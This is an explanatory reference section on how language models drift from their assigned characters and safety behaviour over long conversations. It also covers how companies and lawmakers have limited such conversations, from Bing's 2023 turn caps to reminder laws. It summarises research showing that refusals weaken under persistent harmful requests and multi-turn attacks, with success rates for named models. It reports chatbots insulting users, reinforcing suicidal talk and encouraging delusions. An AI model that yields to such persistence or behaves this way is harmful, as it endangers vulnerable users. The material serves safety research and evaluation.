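Many services use the system prompt to give a model a character, such as a patient tutor. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), by Li, Liu and colleagues, was an early study of how long such instructions last. They had Llama 2 70B talk to a copy of itself and found significant drift from the instructions within eight rounds.

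Li and colleagues attributed this change to attention. The system prompt stays the same size while the conversation grows. In the invented chat from the start of this reference, the 1,000 tokens of instructions make up 83 per cent of the first input and 2 per cent of the hundredth. The share of attention that goes to the system prompt also falls as a chat continues, although attention is not spread evenly over the text.

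Their remedy, split-softmax, pushes the system prompt's share of the model's attention back up. It replaces a share π with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the attention to everything else so that the total is still 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 4 per cent becomes 20 per cent. With k at 1 nothing changes, and with k at 0 the model would attend only to the system prompt. The method needs no retraining, but only someone who can alter the model's internal calculations can use it.

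#### Current models

Newer models also lose their assigned characters. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, 14 from each side. After every four messages, all four models rated the student's latest behaviour on a standard clinical questionnaire scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 54.

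The researchers also tried several ways of reminding the model who it was supposed to be. Each row of the table averages 200 conversations, and the last column compares how fast the score fell once reminders could have an effect.

| What the model received during the chat | First score | Last score | Slower decline than with no help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| A two-sentence reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
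| The full character description, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Advice on the specific behaviours that had faded | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Part of the fall in ratings may be realistic, since a student who has already described a distracting lesson may move on to other things. The friend's later messages also gave the model no cue to stay in character. But the targeted advice worked, which suggests that the models could still play the part when told what was missing. Producing that advice takes a lot of computation, because a second model has to watch the conversation and compare it with the original description. Sending the ordinary reminders only when the ratings had dropped worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule.

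#### Where the character goes

When a model gradually drops a character, it usually returns to its default style. Reani, Zhang and Tian (*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, 2026) replayed 100 scripts of 100 user messages each to three models. Each model answered every script once in its default style, once as a sarcastic adviser who mocks the user, and once as a cold, machine-like adviser. Another model scored all 90,000 replies on 7-point scales for qualities such as empathy and inappropriate communication.

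The table shows how far each assigned style was from the same model's default replies to the same messages, in points on those scales.

| Model | Sarcastic, early turns | Sarcastic, late turns | Cold, early turns | Cold, late turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

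Two of the models lost more than half of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of its sarcasm. All three became warmer when they were supposed to stay cold. The models moved back toward their default behaviour about twice as much in conversations about money, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment.

Whether this counts as a fault depends on the character. Few people would object if a model grew less abusive, but a clinic that wants a neutral tone has reason to complain if the model has turned chatty by the fiftieth question. Reani and colleagues argue that developers should distinguish between limits that prevent harm and defaults that customers ought to be able to change.

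The experiment can't show that length alone caused the change. The researchers used a sliding window, which keeps recent messages and drops older ones, but they don't state its size. If the model's early sarcastic replies drop out of the window, it has fewer examples of its own to imitate. The users' messages were also fixed in advance, so they couldn't change in response to the model's mockery.

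### Drifting from the default character

A model can also drift away from its default character, the polite and helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in the activations of three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Five versions of the instructions for each role, combined with 240 questions, gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model picked out the answers that played the part, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get one list of numbers for each role. They also averaged the activations over answers the model gave as itself. They then subtracted the average of the roles from the average of the ordinary answers to get the Assistant Axis, a direction in the space of activations. Any new reply has a position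 along this axis, nearer to the usual assistant or further away.

Shifting a model's activations along this direction also changes its behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models took on other identities more readily. For example, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo when told to act as an economist. Pushing them toward the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers to jailbreaks that rely on role-play.

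#### Which conversations cause drift

The researchers then had other models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant end throughout coding and writing conversations, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical talk about AI. The pattern was the same for all three tested models, whichever of the three other models played the user.

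The subject of a conversation seems to matter more here than its length. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model in its usual role, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its own experience moved it away from that role. What a user says also depends on the conversation so far, so a chat can still escalate step by step.

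The movement can reverse. In one conversation, a jailbreak got Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical questions. The user then asked ordinary how-to questions, and Qwen's activations returned to the assistant range. Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

Distance from the assistant end is only a moderate predictor of harm. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one turn and a harmful question in the next. Harmful answers were more common when the first reply was further from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 (1 is a perfect relationship). They very rarely followed replies close to the assistant end. A model playing an angel was about as far from the assistant end as one playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

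#### Holding the model in place

Their proposed fix, activation capping, stops the position from falling below a minimum. At each chosen layer of the network, it changes the activations h like this:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it, and τ is the minimum. If the position is above τ, the subtracted term is zero and nothing changes. If τ is 10 and the position has fallen to 7, the formula adds 3v, which brings the position back to 10 without changing anything at right angles to the axis.

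The researchers set τ near the position of a typical assistant reply and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. They chose this setting from many based on its results on those same tests, so the reported results may be slightly too favourable.

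The evidence that capping reduces drift itself comes from a few replayed conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The uncapped model called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped model hedged and did not encourage the belief. In another, uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With the cap, it treated the message as a sign of serious distress. The users' messages stayed the same whatever the model answered, so these cases do not show how a real conversation would have continued. None of the models was a frontier model, and none used step-by-step reasoning.

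### Long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short for a coding agent. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions donated by developers, most of them software work, each with between 28 and 2,484 user turns. For their main comparison, they presented parts of one session, with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, to 23 models from ten organisations.

To test a model partway through a session, the researchers copied the conversation up to that point, asked an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded it, so the questions could not affect the session. One question was about the model's favourite programming language. An assistant in a new conversation typically answers that it has no preferences, but a model that has just read hours of debugging may name Python. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (out of character) to 3 (fully in character). The researchers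 compared these scores with those the same model received after meaningless filler of the same length.

On questions about coding, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after filler. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted how much a model drifted. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0.83 points, while Claude Opus 4.1 lost almost none. In a later test of newer models, Claude Opus 5 lost 1.2 points and GPT-6 lost almost none.

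#### When the drift appears

Across all 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly afterwards. A closer look at the start of the main session showed that some models drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps.

Summarising the older context (compaction) did not reliably undo the drift either. Across 169 compactions in the 57 sessions, the gap changed by an average of 0.03 points. A likely reason is that the drift doesn't depend on the details of the session. When Ding and colleagues shuffled a session or substituted an unrelated one, the effect was about as large. If any real coding work in the context is enough to change a model's tone, a summary of that work may be enough too.

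An exchange of about 78 tokens restored nearly full scores. It reminded the model that it was an AI assistant and showed it the expected form of answer. But on tests of whether models followed formatting rules, a reminder that didn't mention character worked just as well, so the exchange may act as a general prompt to follow instructions.

#### How much weight the result can bear

The average effect across the 57 sessions was only 0.165 points on the 3-point scale, and it depended on the judge. Of five judge models, some measured drift on average and others measured the reverse, and their pooled result was about 1 per cent of the scale. The judges agreed on which models drifted more. Simple measures that need no judge, such as answer length and the number of hedging phrases, also changed in the main session.

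Most of the tests used a window of about 30,000 characters, or roughly 7,500 tokens, though untruncated sessions gave the same pattern. All 23 models in the main comparison read a transcript that a Claude model had produced, so for most of them the experiment measured how they respond to another model's work.

The behaviour was mild. A model does no harm by saying it likes Python, and the models still gave the standard answers when asked whether they were AIs. Four Anthropic models more often added commentary when told to output only a single command. That can be a practical problem if other software depends on the model following the instruction, but it isn't a safety failure.

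Lu and colleagues saw stable behaviour in coding conversations, possibly because they measured the model while it was answering coding questions. Ding and colleagues instead interrupted the work to ask about its tastes and experiences. A model may behave normally while the work continues and show the change only when the subject switches.

### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that a model's drift settles at a stable level over a long conversation. If drift kept growing, a model that was safe at turn 10 could be dangerous at turn 1,000, and nobody could say at which turn to stop testing. They gave models a passage to rewrite under fixed rules, such as exactly three bullet points in a formal tone, and then asked for conflicting changes, such as adding a personal anecdote. They also had models play customers with set goals in simulated shopping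 and airline conversations.

At each turn, they compared the tested model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the standard of good behaviour. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ q(y) × log(q(y)/p(y))

Here q(y) is the probability the tested model gives to a token y, p(y) is the probability GPT-4.1 gives it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. D fluctuated but did not rise steadily in either setting.

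Dongre and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + b × D

If b is negative, the divergence D tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below it. For Llama 3.1 8B in the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so this balance point was 20.4.

A negative b is weaker evidence than it looks that a force pulls the model back. If D varied at random around a fixed average, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would be close to −1 without any such force. Three of the six fitted values are within 0.05 of −1. The fits do suggest that D did not climb steeply, but each covers a conversation of only eight turns, which is too short to rule out a slow climb.

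Two reminders of the goal lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent in the shopping and airline conversations. Results were mixed in the rewriting task, where the estimated balance point fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

Other work also suggests that conversations settle into stable states. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When two copies of the same model talked to each other, their messages settled into a style and content typical of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models talked, each moved towards the other's typical style and content, but not equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and pulled its partners towards its own habits, while GPT-4.1 nano was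 easily influenced. Stable states can also be strange, as in Anthropic's 2025 report, cited by Ko and Geiping, that more than 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 turned from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to near-wordless symbols.

The simulated students with ADHD were still losing their symptoms at the 28th message. Leins and colleagues say this need not contradict *Drift No More?*. They measured distance from the character's behaviour at the start, while that paper measured distance from another model's behaviour. The assistant's questions also remind a simulated shop customer of the goal, whereas the student's friend gave no such reminder. Even if drift levels off, it can do so at an unacceptable level, as with a tutor that always ends up giving away the answers.

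### Refusing less under persistence

Salmani and Lewis used the two-way branching conversations described earlier to measure how refusals change when a person keeps asking for a harmful answer. They tested three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The two harmful aims were to get specialised medical advice that a professional should give, such as doses, and to get dangerous information about building weapons.

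A second copy of the same model played the user and pursued the aim throughout, without any special jailbreak technique. Another model, Llama Guard 4, classified every reply as safe or unsafe.

Salmani and Lewis measure depth by counting individual messages. The opening request is at depth 0, the model's replies are at odd depths, and the user's later messages are at even depths. A conversation of depth 11 therefore contains six replies from the model, and one of depth 101 contains 51.

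For each model and aim, the researchers built ten full trees to depth 11 and followed 2,500 single conversations to depth 101. The table gives the share of replies the classifier judged safe.

| Model | Harmful aim | First reply | Sixth reply (depth 11) | 51st reply (depth 101) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
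| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Safety fell in every row. Between two thirds and three quarters of the total drop happened by the sixth reply, and the rest happened over the next 45. A tester who looked only at first replies would have found nothing unsafe in four of the six rows.

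Persistence also helps an adversary in a simpler way, because the adversary needs only one unsafe reply. If each reply had a 90 per cent chance of being safe, independent of the others and with no decline over the conversation, the chance that all 51 replies were safe would be 0.9^51, or about 0.5 per cent.

#### Why the refusals weakened

The user's messages did not become more openly harmful as the conversations went on. After about the thirtieth to fortieth message, the classifier rated around half or more of the user's messages safe, while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the replies depend on the conversation history as well as the latest message. Once a model has partly complied, its unsafe reply stays in the context and may make further unsafe replies more likely.

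That would fit the theory of Wolf and colleagues, since an unsafe reply should make another unsafe reply more likely, just as a refusal makes another refusal more likely. It also resembles many-shot jailbreaking, except that the model writes the harmful examples itself.

The experiment doesn't prove this explanation. A polite follow-up question can pursue a harmful aim without looking harmful to a classifier. The model playing the user had also been through safety training, so it may have drifted from its role back towards a friendlier default, as the sarcastic advisers did.

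#### Limits of the experiment

The experiment tested small models without the filters that the largest companies use to protect their products. It used only two harmful requests, so the results show that refusals can collapse but not how often they do across all kinds of requests. Conversation depth, the number of tokens, the repetition of the request and the model's earlier concessions all increased together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

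The starting rates are imprecise because each rests on only 20 replies, the two first replies in each of ten trees. By the 3/N rule, a score of 100 per cent is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15 per cent. Even that is far below the 39 to 62 per cent of replies that were unsafe at depth 11.

A more serious worry is that the judge, Llama Guard, is itself a language model, and its verdict on a reply may change when the surrounding conversation has become more hostile. Human reviewers might also judge cautious medical information differently. Salmani and Lewis compared verdicts on whole conversations with verdicts on single turns, but left comparisons with human reviewers and other classifiers to future work.

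### Commercial models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-prompt attacks with attacks spread over several turns on 15 commercial models. They work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so benefits if customers worry about such attacks. They tested each model with 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 470 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

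These are the attack success rates for eight of the models:

| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

The three Amazon models did much better over several turns than on single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. This suggests that longer conversations don't always weaken a model. A single-prompt test would have ranked Nova 2 Lite among the weaker models and GPT-5.4 among the strongest, but Nova 2 Lite did better than GPT-5.4 over several turns.

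The gap between the columns does not measure the effect of length, because Conley and Chang drew the two kinds of attack from different collections and the multi-turn attacker could change tactics after each refusal. To isolate the effect of the number of turns, they would have had to pursue the same harmful aims with the same effort in both kinds of attack. They describe their comparison as a way to find each model's weaknesses, not as a test of causes.

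A developer's settings can affect a model's behaviour as much as the conversation does. Switching on reasoning halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. The tests used models without the filters and system prompts of finished products, and the companies have since released newer models. The results still support testing with both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, because a customer could not predict either success rate from the other.

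### Long conversations in real use

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The statement matters because the company can see how its models behave with real users, while most researchers have to simulate users.

Some of the most serious reports come from lawsuits and the press. Salmani and Lewis describe *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death case filed in Florida federal court in October 2024. According to the complaint, an adolescent became emotionally attached to a Character.AI chatbot over several months and later died by suicide. The complaint alleges that the chatbot failed to redirect conversations about suicide and sometimes reinforced them. In a case reported in Belgium in 2023, a distressed man died by suicide after six weeks of talking to a chatbot called Eliza.

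As Salmani and Lewis point out, these accounts do not establish that the chatbots caused the deaths. The accounts also do not establish that the models' behaviour got worse as the conversations went on, since a chatbot might have answered just as badly on the first day. To find out, an investigator would need the full record and would have to send the same messages to the same model in a fresh chat.

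The experiments with distressed users are suggestive, but they were much shorter than the reported cases, which unfolded over weeks or months. Lu and colleagues saw open-weight models become a simulated user's sole confidant within a single chat. Over months, a person may use many separate chats, or one chat may outgrow the context window, so that the service drops or summarises the early part. Capping the length of a conversation would limit how far the model could drift within it, but would not stop a person from starting another.

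## What happened when companies and lawmakers limited long conversations?

In February 2023 Microsoft limited each conversation with its new Bing chatbot to five turns, after users reported that the chatbot had insulted them or declared its love for them. Microsoft raised the limit to 30 turns within four months and later removed it for business customers. Since then, companies have mostly used reminders instead of hard limits, and the main laws on long conversations take the same approach.

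### Bing's first ten days

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 as a preview for people on a waiting list. It combined web search with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), Bing sent the model the user's message, the recent part of the conversation, Microsoft's instructions and the top search results with each call.

Users soon posted very odd exchanges. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes two of them. In one, the chatbot declared its love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, and told him he was unhappy in his marriage. In the other, a user asked about *Avatar: The Way of Water*. The chatbot replied that the film wasn't out yet because it was still 2022, suggested that the user's phone was faulty, and added, "You have not been a good user."

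Microsoft explained the trouble on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It arose in sessions of 15 or more questions, and the company saw two causes: the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft thought most people would never see the second problem because it took a lot of prompting, though some people had already chatted for two hours at a stretch.

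Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* explained that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions. The company did have some warning, because people in India who tried an earlier version had made similar complaints in November 2022, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*.

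### Five turns a session, 50 a day

On 17 February Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* repeated that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, without the old context. Clearing the context mattered as much as the cap, since a model that still had the old messages could have continued as before.

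The cap limited the number of turns but not the number of tokens. A turn could be a one-line question or a long passage, and search results added more tokens. In its post two days earlier, Microsoft had said it planned to send the model four times as much search material for some factual questions. A five-turn session could therefore grow in tokens without exceeding the cap.

Five turns was also a third of the conversation length at which Microsoft had found problems. The company defended the cap by citing data that the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reports a spokesperson's statement that 90 per cent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. The other 10 per cent had at least 15, which is more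 than five turns even if the count includes the chatbot's replies. So the cap would have interrupted at least one in ten of the earlier conversations, to prevent behaviour that Microsoft itself attributed to "a handful of cases".

### Did the cap work?

A day after the change, Ars Technica's *Microsoft "lobotomized" AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren't happy* (2023) reported that Microsoft had sharply reduced the chatbot's tendency to threaten users or profess love for them.

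Along with the session cap, Microsoft introduced a daily limit and a ban on discussing Bing itself on the same Friday, according to Popular Science. In *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I.*, O'Brien (2023) judged that Microsoft had relied mostly on the length limits, but he also noticed that the chatbot now declined questions it would have answered a week before. The following week, the chatbot ended a conversation when a journalist asked whether she could call it "Sydney", the name of an earlier internal version, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about 'feelings'* (2023). These reports can't show how much of the improvement came from shorter sessions.

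Some of the bad behaviour did not require a long conversation. Pezzone pointed out in *Microsoft is limiting Bing AI's responses so things don't get too weird* that the argument about *Avatar* went from inaccurate to bizarre in fewer than five turns, so the cap would not have stopped it. The capped chatbot also still made factual errors. When Tangermann, in *Microsoft Has "Lobotomized" Its Rebellious Bing AI*, asked it whether the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, it wrongly answered yes.

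Popular Science expected the cap to make it harder for people to gradually persuade the chatbot to break its rules. That is plausible, but most of the weakening that Salmani and Lewis measured had happened by the sixth reply, so even a five-turn cap might have prevented only part of it.

Many early users were angry. Tangermann quotes an editor at New Scientist who thought Microsoft had restricted the chatbot "to the point of being useless", and a programmer who could no longer work through complicated coding problems with it. Others objected to shorter answers or to the chatbot's refusal to discuss feelings, neither of which was related to the number of turns.

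### From five turns to 30

Microsoft first raised the cap after four days, saying that users wanted longer chats back, and kept raising it as its engineers changed the system. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's advertising and web services, said a new version of the chatbot's instructions had to come before any increase in turns, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*. Digital Trends reported that when the cap reached ten, his colleague Yusuf Mehdi credited steady progress on quality. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* joked that the increases were becoming a weekly story. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) covered the next increase, and Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* covered the last.

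| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Microsoft |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Neowin |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 | Neowin |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Digital Trends |
| mid-March | 15 | 150 | Windows Central |
| by 31 March | 20 | 200 | Tech Newsday |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Okemwa |

Within six weeks, Microsoft had raised the cap above 15 questions, the length at which it had first seen trouble. By then it was evidently relying more on its changes to the chatbot, although in April it still listed the cap as its remedy for "conversational drift" and said it was evaluating others. When it raised the limit to 30, it let users continue old conversations that had reached the previous limit.

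The cap's purpose also changed. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Parakhin wrote in September 2023 that "nobody hits 30" and that the limit was now mainly there to slow down bots and remind people to start a new chat when they changed the subject. Microsoft, which had renamed the chatbot Copilot, dropped the daily limit for free users in January 2024, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024). In April it removed both the daily and per-conversation limits for business customers of Copilot for Microsoft 365. Despite Parakhin's claim, some people did hit 30. In May a business user complained on Microsoft's forum, in Zhamatix's *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat* (2024), that the message was "incredibly annoying".

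### Reminders, time limits and chats that Claude can end

#### OpenAI

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT on 4 August 2025, saying they would help people stay in control of their time. In the pop-up shown in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI tells users that they have been chatting for a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break. One of the two buttons is "Keep chatting", so the feature does not limit tokens, turns or minutes. OpenAI did not say what counts as a long session.

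Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gave an example of ChatGPT's safeguards weakening in long conversations. When a user first mentions suicide, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. A similar problem had led Microsoft to cap the length of Bing conversations, but OpenAI chose to strengthen the safeguards and study how to keep them working across separate chats.

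Microsoft had cleared Bing's context, but in 2026 OpenAI did nearly the opposite, adding short summaries of safety-related information to its model's context. In the company's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52 per cent in cases of possible harm to others and by 39 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the summaries.

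#### Character.AI

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, set a hard limit on chat time for users under 18 in October 2025, when it was facing several lawsuits over harm to children. They could chat for two hours a day, and this allowance would shrink until 25 November, when open-ended chat for minors would end altogether (Fortune, 2025). The company did not present two hours as a safe amount. It had already introduced a reminder for all users after an hour of chat, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*.

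Its reason also differed from Microsoft's. The company said it was responding to questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). On that view, a long conversation could harm a young person even if the model's behavior didn't change as the conversation went on. The change affected about a tenth of the service's 20 million users.

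Character.AI replaced chat for minors with a feature that lets them choose how an illustrated story unfolds, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* described how some heavy users took the loss badly. Child-safety advocates praised the ban, though Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would check ages. In January 2026, Meta also paused teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version for them, according to Diallo's *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (2026).

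Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. The company had always struggled to make a profit and had high running costs and legal fees, according to Dupré's *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (2026), so it would be wrong to blame the bankruptcy on the ban. A buyer won the platform at auction for over $32 million, and it will keep operating, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

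#### Anthropic

Since August 2025, some Claude models have been able to end conversations. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents this mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare. Anthropic had observed what looked like distress when users kept pressing for harmful material. Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. It is not supposed to end a chat if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, whereas a fixed cap on length would cut that person off.

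The trigger is therefore persistent abuse, and a polite conversation can run to any length the service accepts. After a chat ends, the user can open a new one at once, or edit an earlier message and continue from there with everything before it still in context.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have focused on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar three-hour rule for users the operator knows are minors, and the notice must also suggest a break.

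China's internet regulator proposed a shorter interval in December 2025, in draft rules on humanlike AI services. Providers would have to show a pop-up encouraging users to pause after two hours of continuous use. They would also have to offer a mode for minors with optional time limits, the closest of these measures to a cap.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to give documentation to the developers who build products on those models. Under Annex XII, the documentation must include the maximum size of inputs and outputs, such as the length of the context window. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

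| Measure | Who receives the information | What it requires | Type of rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's companion law | all users of AI companions | notice at the start and every three hours | reminder |
| California's SB 243 | users known to be minors | notice and suggested break every three hours | reminder |
| China's 2025 draft | users of humanlike services | suggested break after two hours | reminder, with optional time limits for minors |
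| EU AI Act, Annex XII | developers who build on a model | maximum size of inputs and outputs | disclosure |

None of these measures caps the number of tokens in a context or turns in a conversation. Even the laws written with long conversations in mind let companies set the maximum, though some other jurisdiction may impose a cap.

The reminders would also come too late to prevent most of the drift that researchers have measured. If someone sends one message a minute and each turn adds 500 tokens, as in the invented chat at the start of this reference, the conversation has 180 turns and about 90,000 tokens after three hours. A notice on the screen doesn't change the model's input, so it can reduce drift only by persuading the person to stop. The laws have a different aim, which is to keep people from forgetting what they are talking to. California's law also exempts chatbots used only for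 purposes such as technical assistance, so a coding agent can fill its context window without showing a reminder.

Annex XII is the only one of the four that deals with context length directly. It adds little for the leading models, because their makers already publish the context length. It also doesn't require providers to disclose the lengths at which they have tested a model's refusals, so a developer may learn that a model accepts a million tokens but not whether anyone has checked its safety beyond 10,000.

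## What would a limit on context length guarantee, and what would it cost?

A length cap would let a developer test a model on inputs as long as any it will ever receive. It would not make exhaustive testing possible, and it would block many-shot jailbreaking only if the cap were no more than a few pages. What the developer gives up depends on how low the cap is. In experiments published in November 2026, two strong models did most long tasks about as well when they read no more than 16,000 tokens at a time, but few of those experiments tested lower limits.

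### The model from self-driving cars

Companies that make automated vehicles state an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to work. These can include the type of road, the area, the weather and the time of day, according to the definition quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026). In 2021, for example, Germany approved a Mercedes-Benz system that drives without supervision in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h.

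Regulators now build on this idea. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on a draft of the rules, the safety case must show that the manufacturer has tested the system enough for its intended scope. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles on the road and report safety problems.

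The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies design domains to agents built on language models and treats any guarantee as void once an agent acts outside its domain. The domain has five dimensions, including the physical surroundings, what the sensors can detect and who has authorised the action. A hospital robot might be able to cross a crowded corridor safely but still be outside its domain because the hospital bars robots at that hour.

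A length cap is easier to check than most limits on driving conditions, because a service can count tokens exactly, while a car has to judge from its sensors whether fog is too thick. But a speed limit works because of physics, since halving any car's speed cuts its braking distance to roughly a quarter. Nothing similar connects context length to refusals. The same padding made GPT-4.1-nano refuse more often and Grok 4 Fast refuse less. A design domain that specified only length would also leave other conditions unrestricted, much as limiting a car to ten-kilometre trips would still allow it on any road in any weather.

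### Proposals to bound AI systems

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed that developers define design domains for AI in general. She argued that nobody can properly evaluate the risks of a general-purpose model without stated operating conditions, because it has too many possible uses. She also distinguished what a system is meant to do from the harm it must avoid while doing it. For instance, a self-driving car should get into the correct lane before a turn, but must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver to brake or swerve hard. A length cap is an operating condition, so the developer would still have to say what the model must not do within it.

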